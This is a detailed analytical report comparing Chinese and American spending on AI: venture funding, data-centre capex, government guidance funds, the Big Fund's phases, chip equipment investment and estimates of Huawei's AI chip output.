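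| Total | $11.0bn | $10.5bn | $9.1bn |

Hardware and chips together rose from 15% of the money in 2024 to 41% in 2025, when they overtook software. Tng and George link this to demand for computing capacity and to China's wish to depend less on foreign suppliers. Most of the chip money went to designers of specialised processors, including AI accelerators, and very little to chip production. Chip factories cost too much for most venture investors, so these figures are of almost no use for estimating Chinese spending on them.

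The shares for 2026 are less reliable because one deal can change them a lot. Rokid's $2.0 billion round is larger than the whole hardware category, so PitchBook must have classified the company elsewhere, and the round probably accounts for about half of the money in other industries. PitchBook also gives a median chip deal of $230 million, which is more than its $0.1 billion total for chips, so chip funding may not have collapsed.

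PitchBook's note has no matching breakdown for the United States, but a minimum share for American model developers can be calculated. Worldwide AI venture funding was $255.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook data in Bamboo Works, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI received 67.3% of it, about $172 billion. These three therefore received at least two-thirds of American AI venture capital, since that would be their share even if all the other funding had also gone to American companies. In China, all software companies together received one-third over almost the same period, and many of them sell business software and develop no models of their own.

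Chinese venture investors put a larger share of their money outside AI models, but the quarter was extreme, and the American developers will spend some of the money they raised on data centres. The comparison also leaves out the in-house model teams at Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Including them would raise China's share for models.

Chinese hardware and chip companies raised $4.3 billion in 2025, a small sum in absolute terms. American investors would have matched it by putting 2.5% of their $175 billion into the same industries. They very likely did, but this isn't certain without a breakdown of American investment.

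### What changed in 2026

Chinese and American AI capex both roughly doubled from 2025 to 2026. Rhodium forecasts a 103% rise for China, which implies about 459 billion yuan ($68 billion) in 2025, close to Moody's figure of $65 billion. If American companies spent six times as much in 2025, as CICC says, their total was about $390 billion, compared with more than $785 billion in 2026. Chinese spending therefore went from about a sixth of American spending to between a sixth and a fifth, while the gap grew from about $325 billion to at least $620 billion.

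Two sources suggest that China has been catching up faster, but their ratios probably use a narrower group of Chinese companies or a broader group of American ones. UBS put Chinese internet companies' capex at one-tenth of the American level in 2025, and BOFIT cites a Rhodium estimate of about one to ten for data-centre investment that year. Rhodium's current figures imply that China invested $68 billion in 2025. If American investment was ten times that, or $680 billion, it would have grown by less than a fifth to reach $800 billion in 2026, whereas the other figures show it doubling.

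Over a longer period, Chinese companies appear to have fallen further behind. ChinAI's *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants* summarises a Chinese article that puts the ratio of Chinese to American spending at 1 to 6 in 2020 and 1 to 10 in 2024. The article compares seven Chinese companies with four American ones and leaves out ByteDance. Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, warns that the article gives no source for some of its other claims.

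Fundraising grew faster than capital spending. According to UDN's *陸上半年AI融資市佔近五成*, the Chinese start-up database IT Juzi recorded more than 300 billion yuan (about $44 billion) of AI funding in the first half of 2026. That exceeded the total for all of 2025 and made up nearly half of all start-up funding in China. *半年融资2270亿* (覃, 2026) gives a lower figure of 227 billion yuan for what appears to be the same half-year.

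Model developers such as DeepSeek, StepFun and Moonshot attracted the most money, UDN reports, but robotics companies also did well. If the figure in Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (July 2026) covers the same six months as IT Juzi's, embodied AI received the equivalent of almost a third of Chinese AI funding. This share is rough because the two sources may classify companies differently.

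The surge has not closed the gap with the United States. PitchBook's Chinese total for 2026 had reached $9.1 billion by 12 April, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together raised 19 times as much in the first quarter alone. Chinese share prices have since fallen, which makes it harder for companies to raise money on the stock market. The STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, dropped 43% between late July and November, according to Stan.

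Rhodium expects Chinese capital spending on AI to rise by nearly 40% in 2027, to $193 billion, but Moody's expects Chinese spending to stay at $140–165 billion while American spending approaches $1 trillion. If American spending reaches that level, China would spend about 19% as much as the United States under Rhodium's forecast and 14–17% as much under Moody's.

### AI's weight in each economy

Relative to the size of its economy, the United States invests almost four times as much in AI as China, so its larger economy explains only part of its lead. China's AI capex of 932 billion yuan is about 0.7% of its GDP of roughly 140 trillion yuan, while the American total of $800 billion is about 2.6% of a GDP of roughly $31 trillion. AI is also a small part of China's total investment. Rhodium expects its share to reach only 1.5–2% by 2027, according to Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026).

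In the third quarter of 2025, the big Chinese cloud providers spent 10% of their revenue on capital expenditure, compared with 27% for the American ones, according to figures in Yicai Global.

AI's contribution to economic growth differs by a similar factor. The Forum team expects rising investment by the major American cloud providers to add nearly 1.3 percentage points to American GDP growth in 2026. For China, it expects AI-related capital spending by all companies to add less than 0.4 points, The Korea Times reports. Since the Chinese figure covers more companies, the real difference is probably a little larger. Lu says that AI drives about half of the American economy, presumably meaning half of its growth. A contribution of 1.3 points would be half if the economy grew by 2.6%.

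Both of the Forum's figures probably overstate how much AI adds to domestic production. Chinese AI capex is rising by about 473 billion yuan in 2026, or 0.34% of GDP, and American AI capex by about $395 billion, or 1.3% of GDP. These percentages include imports, which make up much of the equipment in both countries' data centres. They are almost the same as the Forum's figures, so the Forum may not have subtracted imports either.

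These contributions to growth also depend on how fast investment rises, not on its level. If Chinese companies spend the same amount on AI in 2027 as in 2026, which would be consistent with Moody's forecast, AI capital spending will add nothing to Chinese growth that year, even though it will still be more than twice its 2025 level.

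## What do the Chinese and American governments pay for?

Most of the Chinese public money that researchers have traced to AI buys shares in companies through guidance funds, while most of the recorded American federal money pays for research. Both sums are small next to what the big technology companies spend on data centres. Both governments also give help that is rarely counted in any total, such as cheap computing in China and tax relief in the United States.

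### How a guidance fund works

China's planning agency introduced guidance funds in 2005. A ministry, province or city sets up a fund, announces a fundraising target and puts in part of the money. *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Luong, 2024) puts the government's part at 20–30% of the target. Outside investors are supposed to supply the rest, but these are often state-owned companies and state banks, so the "private" share can be public money too. *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away* (Boullenois, Tian and Gormley, 2024) reports that government bodies supplied 41% of the capital in Chinese investment funds of all kinds in 2023, and that government bodies and state-owned companies together supplied 78%.

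Many guidance funds put most of their money into other funds, which invest in companies or in yet more funds. *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, by Wei, Ang and Jia, describes a national fund for emerging industries with a target of 40 billion yuan. One of its main sub-funds raised about 18 billion yuan and invested 4.5 billion of that in sub-funds of its own. News reports could quote any of these three figures, but none of them measures how much money companies received.

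A guidance fund's announced size is only a target. In early 2020, according to CSET, 1,741 funds were aiming for 11 trillion yuan and had raised 4.76 trillion, or 43%. By the end of 2024, investors had committed 6.44 trillion yuan against a target of 10.39 trillion, or 62%, according to figures in Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Those figures exclude funds for public infrastructure partnerships. Investors usually pay the money they have committed in instalments, as a fund finds deals. Wei and colleagues found that only 26% of funds had met their target by 2021 and only about a third had made any investment at all. They blame a shortage of good private partners and start-ups, turnover among local leaders, and the difficulty of judging a fund's performance.

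The data are also poor. For June 2019, one Chinese database recorded 4 trillion yuan in place and another recorded 2 trillion, according to The East is Read's *Lan Xiaohuan on government industry guidance funds in China*.

Local governments use the funds to compete for companies. They often require companies that take the money to bring some investment back to the local economy. Wang writes that officials change posts every three to five years, so they prefer projects that show results before their next review. They also tend to choose whatever priority the central government names. After it published guidelines on humanoid robots in 2023, state-backed investors from Shenzhen, Beijing and Shanghai all bought shares in Unitree, a robot maker based in Hangzhou. Luong quotes a Chinese market research firm's finding that many regions set up AI funds although they had few AI companies.

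### Where the state funds' money went

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, by Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), is the most thorough study of Chinese government venture investment. They combined two databases of Chinese investment deals with company registration records, which list shareholders, and found 1,863 government venture funds. Because 73% of the funds' money went into other funds, they traced it through up to four layers of shareholdings to firms that make or sell something. They linked more than 90% of the money to 45,419 such firms.

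The study counts a firm as an AI firm if its registered business description contains any of a list of keywords. The list includes "machine learning" and "computer vision", but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation", so a maker of conventional welding robots would probably qualify. About 1.4 million Chinese firms qualify. By 2023 they had produced an average of 0.9 software products each, which suggests that many of them do not develop AI. The study's AI total therefore combines investment in AI with investment in related fields, and no published figures separate the two.

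Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Summaries often combine this result with the $912 billion for all industries, which is harder to interpret because the paper defines it in two ways. In the introduction, it is money invested in the decade to mid-2023, but in the data section, it is the funds' total capital. If the second definition is right, some of the $912 billion may not have reached companies yet, and the average of $91 billion a year is too high. Stanford SCCEI repeats the first definition and adds that 23% of the money went to 1.4 million AI firms, but 1.4 million is the number of registered AI firms, and fewer than 1% of them received any.

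The 23% is presumably a share of the money that Beraja and colleagues could trace to firms, since $184 billion is 20% of $912 billion but 23% of about $800 billion.

Private venture funds put 21% of their money into AI firms, almost the same share as government funds. Four of the top five industries by investment were also the same for both, including software as well as electronics and chip manufacturing. At this level of detail, government funds show no special preference for AI or for hardware. The two differ more clearly in where they invest. Private funds cluster in the rich coastal provinces, while government funds also invest in poorer inland provinces, where there may be hardly any private investors.

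Government funds also chose less established firms than private investors did. Before investment, AI firms with government backing had about one more software product than comparable firms without venture funding, and those with private backing had about three more. By the end of 2023, these leads had grown to about seven and eighteen. The government-backed firms grew faster in percentage terms, by about 500% compared with 400%, but from a lower base, and they fell further behind the privately backed firms in number of products. A count of software products doesn't measure their quality or sales, and the comparison can't show how the same firms would have done without the money.

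Of the 9,623 government-backed AI firms, 4,115 also received private venture investment. The government invested first in about 71% of these cases, though that figure seems to cover only the 3,600 firms founded after 2010. Beraja and colleagues think private investors take a government investment as a sign that officials favour the firm. This has some support, since private investment was 21 percentage points more likely to follow when a fund from the firm's home region had invested directly than when a fund from elsewhere had invested through intermediaries. If private investors cared only about the cash, its source and route should matter less.

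But the order alone is weak evidence that government money attracts private investment. Regulations direct guidance funds to invest in young firms, as Wei and colleagues note, so government money would often come first even if private investors ignored it. Funds may also choose to invest directly in firms that would have attracted private money anyway.

### Why the $184 billion does not fit into an annual total

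The $184 billion averages about $7.7 billion a year over its 24 years. Adding that to Stanford HAI's figure of $12.4 billion for Chinese private AI investment in 2025 would give about $20 billion.

But the average is misleading because most of the money came late. Beraja and colleagues show that government investment in AI firms grew steadily from 2015. Their paper gives the yearly amounts only in a chart, but assuming nine-tenths of the total came between 2015 and 2023, the average for those years was about $18 billion a year. Neither average describes 2025. Governments have set up fewer new funds since 2019, but Beijing has recently launched large ones.

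Some of the government money may also be included in the private investment figure already. Firms with both government and private investors account for 52% of the government funds' AI portfolio, and a database of private companies may record the full amount of a funding round they shared. Shared rounds are common among leading firms. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021) lists the investors in the 20 leading privately owned Chinese technology firms at the end of 2017, and they include local governments, the national pension fund and the sovereign wealth fund. Adding government money without counting some of it twice would require matching the two sets of deals round by round.

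### Newer funds and cheap computing

In January 2025 two Chinese ministries set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion). It invests in young companies across the industry, from computing and data to robots and self-driving vehicles, so part of the money will go to fields adjacent to AI models. The fund will presumably invest its capital over several years, and the total is less than half of what Alibaba invested in its last fiscal year.

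A larger national fund for start-ups followed within a year, with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) for chips, quantum technology, medicines, AI and other priorities. It invests in three regional funds, which invest in smaller funds that private managers usually run. Wang reports that the regional funds have registered capital of roughly 30 to 47 billion yuan each, which comes to more than 100 billion in total. That total includes the national fund's money, so adding the national and regional figures together would count it twice. Beijing hopes that the fund will eventually draw in a trillion yuan from regional governments and private investors, but past targets give little reason to rely on that figure.

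Public support for computing is harder to value. A compute voucher pays part of a developer's bill for using a data centre. If a city covers 30 yuan of a 100-yuan bill, total spending is still 100 yuan, and adding the voucher to the full bill would wrongly give 130. China is also building a national network to pool the capacity of public and private data centres, according to RAND. The network could increase the use of existing chips without much new investment, in which case it would hardly show up in spending figures. At about $60 billion a year, the draft five-year plan for data centres would be far larger than any of these funds if Beijing carries it out.

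### Early guesses about research budgets

For a time, American officials believed that the Chinese government was spending far more on AI than their own. A US Air Force general said in 2018 that China would spend $70 billion by 2020, but MIT Technology Review called the origin of that figure something of a mystery. In early 2019 the think tank CNAS (2019) put total Chinese government spending on AI "in the tens of billions of dollars" and said that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan.

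In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a report for CSET, Acharya and Arnold (2019) estimated AI's share of China's public research spending in 2018. For basic research, they searched grants from China's national science foundation and found that 1–3% concerned AI. For applied research and development, they read calls for proposals from a large state programme and estimated a share of 3–10%. Together, these shares implied $1.7–5.7 billion of spending on civilian AI research. They added a very rough upper limit of $2.7 billion for military research, and concluded with moderate to high confidence that China was not spending tens of billions a year. They excluded guidance funds because buying shares in a company is not research.

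The applied share accounts for nearly all of the estimate, and it is unreliable. When the Science and Technology Policy Institute, an American government-funded research centre, checked the same programme, it found that only 0.7% of the money went to AI. Using that share would reduce the civilian total to around half a billion dollars, though the institute did not make this calculation and concluded that no credible estimate of the total was possible. The early work is therefore useful mainly for correcting the $70 billion figure. It covers a period before ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what China currently spends on research.

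### What the American government pays for

Stanford HAI counts $20.4 billion of U.S. federal spending on AI between 2013 and 2024. This includes $15.9 billion in research grants, $3.9 billion in ordinary contracts, and $0.65 billion in "other transaction agreements", which are flexible contracts that agencies often use for prototypes. Annual spending grew from about $0.5 billion in 2018 to $5.9 billion in 2024. Most of the grant money comes from the National Science Foundation and the health department, which funds medical research. A good part of it therefore probably pays for using AI in science and medicine rather than for developing more capable models.

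| Public money for AI | Period | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government funds, shares in AI firms (Beraja and colleagues) | 2000–2023 | $184bn | $7.7bn on average |
| Chinese civilian research (Acharya and Arnold) | 2018 | $1.7–5.7bn | $1.7–5.7bn |
| Chinese military purchases (CSET, in South China Morning Post) | 2020 | $1.6–2.7bn | $1.6–2.7bn |
| American federal grants and contracts (Stanford HAI) | 2013–2024 | $20.4bn | $1.7bn on average, $5.9bn in 2024 |

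Adding up the Chinese rows and comparing the total with the American row would be misleading, because the rows mix share purchases with grants and contracts, cover different years and use different definitions of AI.

The defence figures are especially weak. The Department of Defense accounted for about $600 million, or 74%, of the $810 million that US federal agencies committed to AI contracts and other transaction agreements in 2024. CSET's estimate for the Chinese military is several times larger, but this does not show that China's military spends more on AI, because the two figures were calculated differently. CSET extrapolated from 18,300 public contracts to a yearly total for "AI-related technologies". For the US figure, Stanford HAI added up recorded payments in which it could identify AI. In both countries, public contract records leave out secret programmes, and a contract for a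 drone or missile may not mention much of the AI it contains.

The American total leaves out tax relief, which may be worth more than the grants. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment from their taxable profit in the year they buy it. A company that buys $1 billion of servers and pays tax at 21% would save $210 million immediately, instead of $42 million a year if it deducted the cost evenly over five years. The total saving is the same, but having the money earlier is worth about $19 million at an interest rate of 5%, or roughly 2% of the price. On $400 billion of servers, that would be about $7.6 billion, more than all federal AI grants and contracts in 2024. This calculation is simplified, and the 2025 law itself added less, because companies could already deduct much of the cost early under the previous rules. China also gives tax relief, but Boullenois and colleagues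 note that it is hard to separate from grants because Chinese companies report some of it in the same line of their accounts.

American public investment funds are much smaller than Chinese ones. The closest American equivalent to China's guidance funds is a federal programme for small businesses. By Wang's comparison, the programme held about a twentieth as much at its peak in 2025 as investors had committed to the guidance funds. President Trump has discussed partnerships that would give the government a share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's profits. The American Action Forum, a think tank, says Congress would have to create a sovereign wealth fund before the government could hold shares in the two companies.

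### Waste, or the price of an industry?

The clearest evidence of waste in China concerns data centres. A national plan was meant to move computing to the western provinces, where power is cheaper. Developers proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside those provinces. Many centres have since stood idle or run at 20–30% of capacity, Wang reports, and more than 100 projects have been scrapped. Yet RAND found that ByteDance and Baidu complained of too little compute. The idle centres may have the wrong chips or be in the wrong places. If so, money spent on them adds much less to China's AI capacity than the spending totals suggest.

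The closure of about 80,000 Chinese AI companies in the past two years is also often cited, but it is weaker evidence. If the 1.4 million registered AI firms are the right comparison, only about 6% closed, which is too few to call a collapse.

The main argument for accepting losses comes from electric cars. About 500 Chinese electric-vehicle ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies, and roughly 400 later closed. The survivors' cars had become cheap enough to compete abroad, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Wang thinks AI may follow the same path, and points out that competition among more than 100 Chinese language models cut the price of using them by over 90%.

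The argument has some merit, because a failed carmaker leaves behind suppliers and trained engineers that its rivals can use. But the electric-car industry was chosen as an example because it succeeded, and a fair test would also count the industries where subsidies produced nothing. It is also unclear how much of the progress in AI the state paid for. RAND credits private technology firms with most of it, and many of the companies in the price war, such as Alibaba and Baidu, had plenty of their own money.

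Building an industry through many failures also requires investors who can afford to lose money, and Chinese state funds have little tolerance for losses. Officials fear that a bad investment will look like corruption, so they tend to treat shares like loans, according to Boullenois and colleagues. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals now include a clause that makes the company buy back the investor's shares if it misses a target, such as a date for listing on the stock market. In about two-thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. These terms discourage the risky, long-term projects that the funds were set up to support.

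Beraja and colleagues, whose results are the most favourable to the funds, say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation was worth the money. The spending is harder to justify for idle data centres than it was for cars, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years whether or not anyone uses them.

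## How much of China's chip spending is AI spending?

AI chips probably account for less than a fifth of China's spending on equipment for chip factories. Chipmakers in China bought $49.3 billion of equipment in 2025, and by a rough estimate, $2–9 billion of that went into capacity for AI chips. Most of the rest makes ordinary chips for products such as cars, phones and appliances. China spends far more on chip factories than the United States, but American companies buy most of their AI chips from factories in Taiwan.

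### What chip investment buys

An AI accelerator combines a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stores data and quickly supplies it to the logic die. HBM is made of stacked layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. According to Epoch AI, the logic die and the HBM sit side by side on a base with thousands of tiny connections. The industry calls this assembly step advanced packaging.

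The logic die needs an advanced factory, which here means one that can make chips of the 7-nanometre class or better. Chipmakers label their generations in nanometres, and a smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area. SMIC is the only Chinese manufacturer that mass-produces chips this advanced for outside customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*.

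| What the money buys | What AI accelerators need from it | What else it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic factories | Logic dies | Phone processors |
| Older logic factories | Power and networking parts for AI servers | Cars, appliances, phones, industrial machines |
| Memory factories | HBM | Memory for phones, computers and ordinary servers |
| Packaging plants | Joining logic dies to HBM | Simpler packaging for almost every chip |
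| Chipmaking equipment | Tools for all these factories | The same tools, for other chips |
| Chip design | Accelerator designs | Designs for every other kind of chip |

SMIC's sales show how broad the chip market is. In the second quarter of 2026, consumer electronics brought in 44% of its revenue, phones 17%, industry and cars 17%, computers and tablets 16%, and wearable and connected devices 7%, according to Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026). These figures can't show AI's share because none of the categories covers data centres alone.

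Older factories also supply AI data centres. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said most of that quarter's surge in AI demand was for chips other than the main processors, such as power-management chips and parts for optical links. Some of these factories' capacity would count as AI-specific, but SMIC doesn't publish how much.

### The three phases of the Big Fund

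The Big Fund, China's national chip fund, has moved only gradually towards AI. Phase I had a registered capital of 138.7 billion yuan and Phase II had 204 billion, according to Taipei Times (2024). Phase III has 344 billion.

| Phase | Capital | What it mainly bought |
|---|---|---|
| I (2014) | 138.7bn yuan | Shares in chip manufacturers |
| II (2019) | 204bn yuan | More manufacturing, memory makers, some suppliers |
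| III (2024) | 344bn yuan | So far, mainly equipment and materials, packaging and AI chips |

Phase I put 60–70% of its money into chip manufacturing and only about 1% each into equipment and materials, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). TrendForce's *China's Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) reports that Phase II's largest investment was $1.5 billion in SMIC. Phase II also bought shares in China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC. According to MERICS, Phase II still spent heavily on manufacturing, although the government designed it to fix weak points in the supply chain.

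Phase III has moved further from ordinary factories. Its most active arm, for equipment and materials, has 71 billion yuan, according to DQIndia's *China's Big Fund Phase III invests in lithographic material related company*. One of its main deals put 450 million yuan into a company that makes machines for stacking chips, including HBM. Another arm invests in designers of AI chips. But the disclosed deals account for little of the 344 billion yuan, and it is not certain what else the fund has bought. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) say in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Phase III put $2 billion into CXMT, whereas TrendForce's article attributes the fund's direct stake in CXMT to Phase II.

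The money also arrives slowly. China Construction Bank, one of Phase III's 19 shareholders, will pay its 21.5 billion yuan over ten years, according to the South China Morning Post. If the other shareholders do the same, the fund will receive about 34 billion yuan ($4.8 billion) a year. All About Industries' *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry* reports that Phase III will run for 15 years. Spread over that whole period, the money would come to only 23 billion yuan a year. If Phase II invested all its money before Phase III began, it spent about 41 billion yuan a year. Phase III, though the largest phase, may therefore have a smaller annual budget than Phase II.

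Phase III's $47.5 billion total works out to $4.8 billion a year, which could pay for about a tenth of the $49.3 billion that chipmakers in China spent on equipment in 2025. Mistakenly quoting the total as a year's spending would make it look as if the fund had paid for nearly all of that equipment.

Besides the Big Fund, provinces and cities invest in chip companies, and a fund owned by the city of Shenzhen often invests alongside Huawei. MERICS found that semiconductors get the heaviest state support, while the government leaves the software for building models largely to big technology companies and gives model developers less direct help. This is good evidence that the state favours hardware, but it doesn't show that most of the money pays for AI chips. Hua Hong, for example, a manufacturer financed by the Big Fund, is best known for older generations of chips.

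### Why China wants its own chips

The main motive for the spending is to replace foreign chips and equipment that export controls can cut off. Huawei's loss of access to TSMC showed the risk. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for an "independent and controllable" AI industry, covering hardware and software.

But the controls can't be the original reason, since the Big Fund began in 2014. All About Industries describes the fund's earlier aim as making Chinese chipmakers competitive. The controls have made an existing policy more urgent, and Chinese buyers are replacing foreign suppliers well beyond AI. Zhao said production for the Chinese market shifted to China fastest in analogue chips in 2025, followed by display drivers, image sensors and memory, according to MForum.ru's *SMIC продолжит наращивать мощности по производству полупроводников на кремниевых пластинах* (2026). A desire for self-reliance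 therefore explains the investment in both older chips and AI chips.

The controls have also made chip manufacturing more profitable in China. Without competition from TSMC, SMIC can charge Chinese AI chip designers more. Its net profit nearly tripled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, when it was using 93.7% of its capacity. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey of 60 Chinese technology executives, reported by Tom's Hardware, companies planned to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on local chips over the next year, up from 30%.

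Private companies now have their own reasons to invest, and relaxing the controls might not reverse this. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes industry observers who call the shift irreversible. It was published in Global Times, a state-run newspaper with an interest in saying so, but the investment figures are consistent with their claim. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (BOFIT, 2026) reports that Chinese investment in chips rose sharply in the first seven months of 2026 while total investment fell.

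### Estimating the AI share

The best starting point is the $49.3 billion of equipment sales in China in 2025 reported by SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association. This figure excludes land and buildings but includes equipment for foreign-owned plants in China, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, so it covers more than investment by Chinese companies.

SEMI says that Chinese chipmakers invested in "mature nodes and select advanced capacity", but it does not break down the total. The growth rates in a forecast by SEMI (2026) imply that logic factories accounted for about 49% of equipment spending worldwide in 2025 and DRAM factories for about 21%. If China's spending was split the same way, roughly $24 billion went to logic and $10 billion to DRAM.

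The estimate then needs three more assumptions:

- **Advanced factories take 20–50% of logic spending.** SMIC plans to add about 40,000 wafers a month of capacity in 2026. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which dies are cut.) Patel and colleagues expect its advanced capacity to grow by 15,000, or 38% of that. Other Chinese manufacturers mostly build older capacity, which lowers the national share, but advanced lines cost more per wafer, which raises it.
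- **AI takes 25–50% of advanced logic.** This is Rhodium Group's range for SMIC in 2027.
- **HBM takes 9–30% of DRAM spending.** Epoch AI gives 9% as HBM's share of CXMT's wafers in 2026 and says that it could exceed 30% by 2030.

| Equipment spending in China, 2025 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | $24bn | $24bn |
| Share for advanced factories | 20% | 50% |
| AI's share of advanced factories | 25% | 50% |
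| **AI logic** | **$1.2bn** | **$6.0bn** |
| DRAM | $10bn | $10bn |
| HBM's share | 9% | 30% |
| **AI memory** | **$0.9bn** | **$3.0bn** |
| **Total for AI chips** | **$2.1bn** | **$9.0bn** |
| **Share of $49.3bn** | **4%** | **18%** |

The lower estimate is probably too low. It includes only $4.8 billion for all advanced logic factories, but Huawei alone bought $7.3 billion of chipmaking tools in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues. Unless Huawei spent much of that on older generations of chips, advanced factories accounted for more than 20% of the total.

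The estimate also leaves out packaging, testing and the older chips in AI servers. If a tenth of the spending on older logic factories served AI data centres, counting it would add $1 billion to $2 billion to the estimate.

Memory could push the total higher. CXMT was expected to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026, so it may have spent more than 30% of its new investment on HBM. Some AI chips also use ordinary memory. But even if all $10 billion of DRAM spending counted as AI investment, the high total would be $16 billion, or about a third of chip spending. For AI to account for most of the spending, China's breakdown would have to differ greatly from the worldwide one.

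AI's share looks much smaller when measured by capacity. China can process about 2.4 million wafers a month, according to an estimate that MForum.ru attributes to SEMI. By the end of 2026, AI might use 15,000–30,000 wafers a month of SMIC's advanced capacity and 30,000 of CXMT's, or about 2% of the national total. This is consistent with AI's larger share of spending, because the national total includes older factories built over many years, and advanced factories cost more to equip per wafer.

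Adding $2–9 billion to China's 2025 AI capex of about $68 billion would raise it by 3–13%. This sum would count some money twice, because the capex already includes chip purchases.

### From a new factory to a working AI chip

Equipment bought in one year may not produce AI chips until several years later, because the manufacturer has to install it, get the process working and reduce the number of faulty chips. Huawei bought almost no chipmaking tools in 2022 but was the world's fourth-largest customer for them in 2024. Its two dedicated factories were still not fully operational in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Memory has taken longer, even though CXMT dates from 2016. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by November 2026.

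Epoch AI assumes that, even in a working factory, it takes five months from starting a wafer to finishing an AI chip. HBM capacity that opens in December 2026 would therefore add nothing to chip output until about May 2027.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026. Much of this output still depends on foreign parts or on compromises in design:

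| Huawei's AI chips in 2026 (Epoch AI) | Number | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory similar to that in phones, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the chips use Chinese HBM, and if Downing is right about HBM production, even 240,000 may be too many. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are also very uncertain.

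In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected China to make enough HBM for only 250,000–300,000 Huawei chips in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate is similar, although its model uses estimates of CXMT's capacity from Patel's firm. Huawei can produce many more chips than that mainly because it designed the 950PR to work without HBM. The chip suits the part of inference that needs less memory bandwidth.

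Estimates for earlier years vary widely. MERICS says that Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips in 2024, while Patel and colleagues say that it shipped 507,000. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but like Huawei it depends on SMIC.

Demand exceeds supply, as Huawei admitted in September 2026 (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Sources disagree about the cause. Liang and Li's *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026) blames the shortage of advanced logic capacity, while Patel and colleagues blame a shortage of HBM. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and say that Huawei needs at most 20,000 to make millions of dies a month. But Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports*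 (2026) puts China's entire advanced output at less than 20,000. If Reuters' figure is right, SMIC doesn't have that spare capacity, and more HBM alone would not produce many more chips. Part of the difference may be that one figure measures capacity and the other output.

Evidence on SMIC's yield, the share of its dies that work, is thin. An automatically generated summary of Caixin's *U.S. and Chinese Chipmakers Tread Different Paths in AI Gold Rush* (2025) puts Chinese yields for AI chips below 20% in October 2025. A simple model suggests that this is plausible. If defects fall at random across a wafer, then:

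yield = e^(−D × A)

A is the die area and D is the number of defects per unit area. In Epoch AI's example, a factory has a 70% yield on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. At the same defect rate, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The yield would be about 18% for Huawei's main 2025 chip, which used dies of about 665 square millimetres, and about 35% for its 2026 chips, which use dies of about 400 square millimetres. The 70% is only an assumption, but the calculation shows how smaller dies could give Huawei about twice as much working silicon from each wafer without any improvement in SMIC's process.

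### Does China spend more on chips than the United States?

China spends more than the United States on domestic chip factories. Sales of chipmaking equipment in China were $49.3 billion in 2025, 4.5 times North America's $10.9 billion, according to SEMI.

This gap does not show in the headline figures for government support and company plans. The American CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion, slightly more than the Big Fund's Phase III, as Wang points out. That total is spread over several years and covers research as well as factories, but excludes a separate tax credit for chip plants. Much of it consists of grants rather than share purchases. In March 2025 TSMC raised its planned investment in Arizona to $165 billion, but this pledge also covers many years. North American equipment spending fell by 20% in 2025.

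Equipment figures leave out chip design, on which American companies spend heavily. Nvidia reported spending $12.9 billion on research and development in its fiscal year to January 2025, more than North American factories spent on equipment that year. Moore Threads, a Chinese rival, spent about 3.8 billion yuan (roughly $0.5 billion) on research in three years, according to the Caixin summary. Adding Nvidia's research to North American equipment spending gives about $24 billion, half of China's equipment spending. Including research by AMD, Broadcom, Intel and other American companies would narrow the gap further and might close it, so China's lead is certain only for spending on factories.

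Even China's lead in factories is misleading for AI chips, because so much of the American supply comes from Taiwan. Spending on chipmaking equipment in Taiwan rose by 90% in 2025 to $31.5 billion, an increase SEMI attributes to demand for AI and other high-performance computing. That increase, about $15 billion, was larger than the high estimate for all Chinese spending on AI chip equipment.

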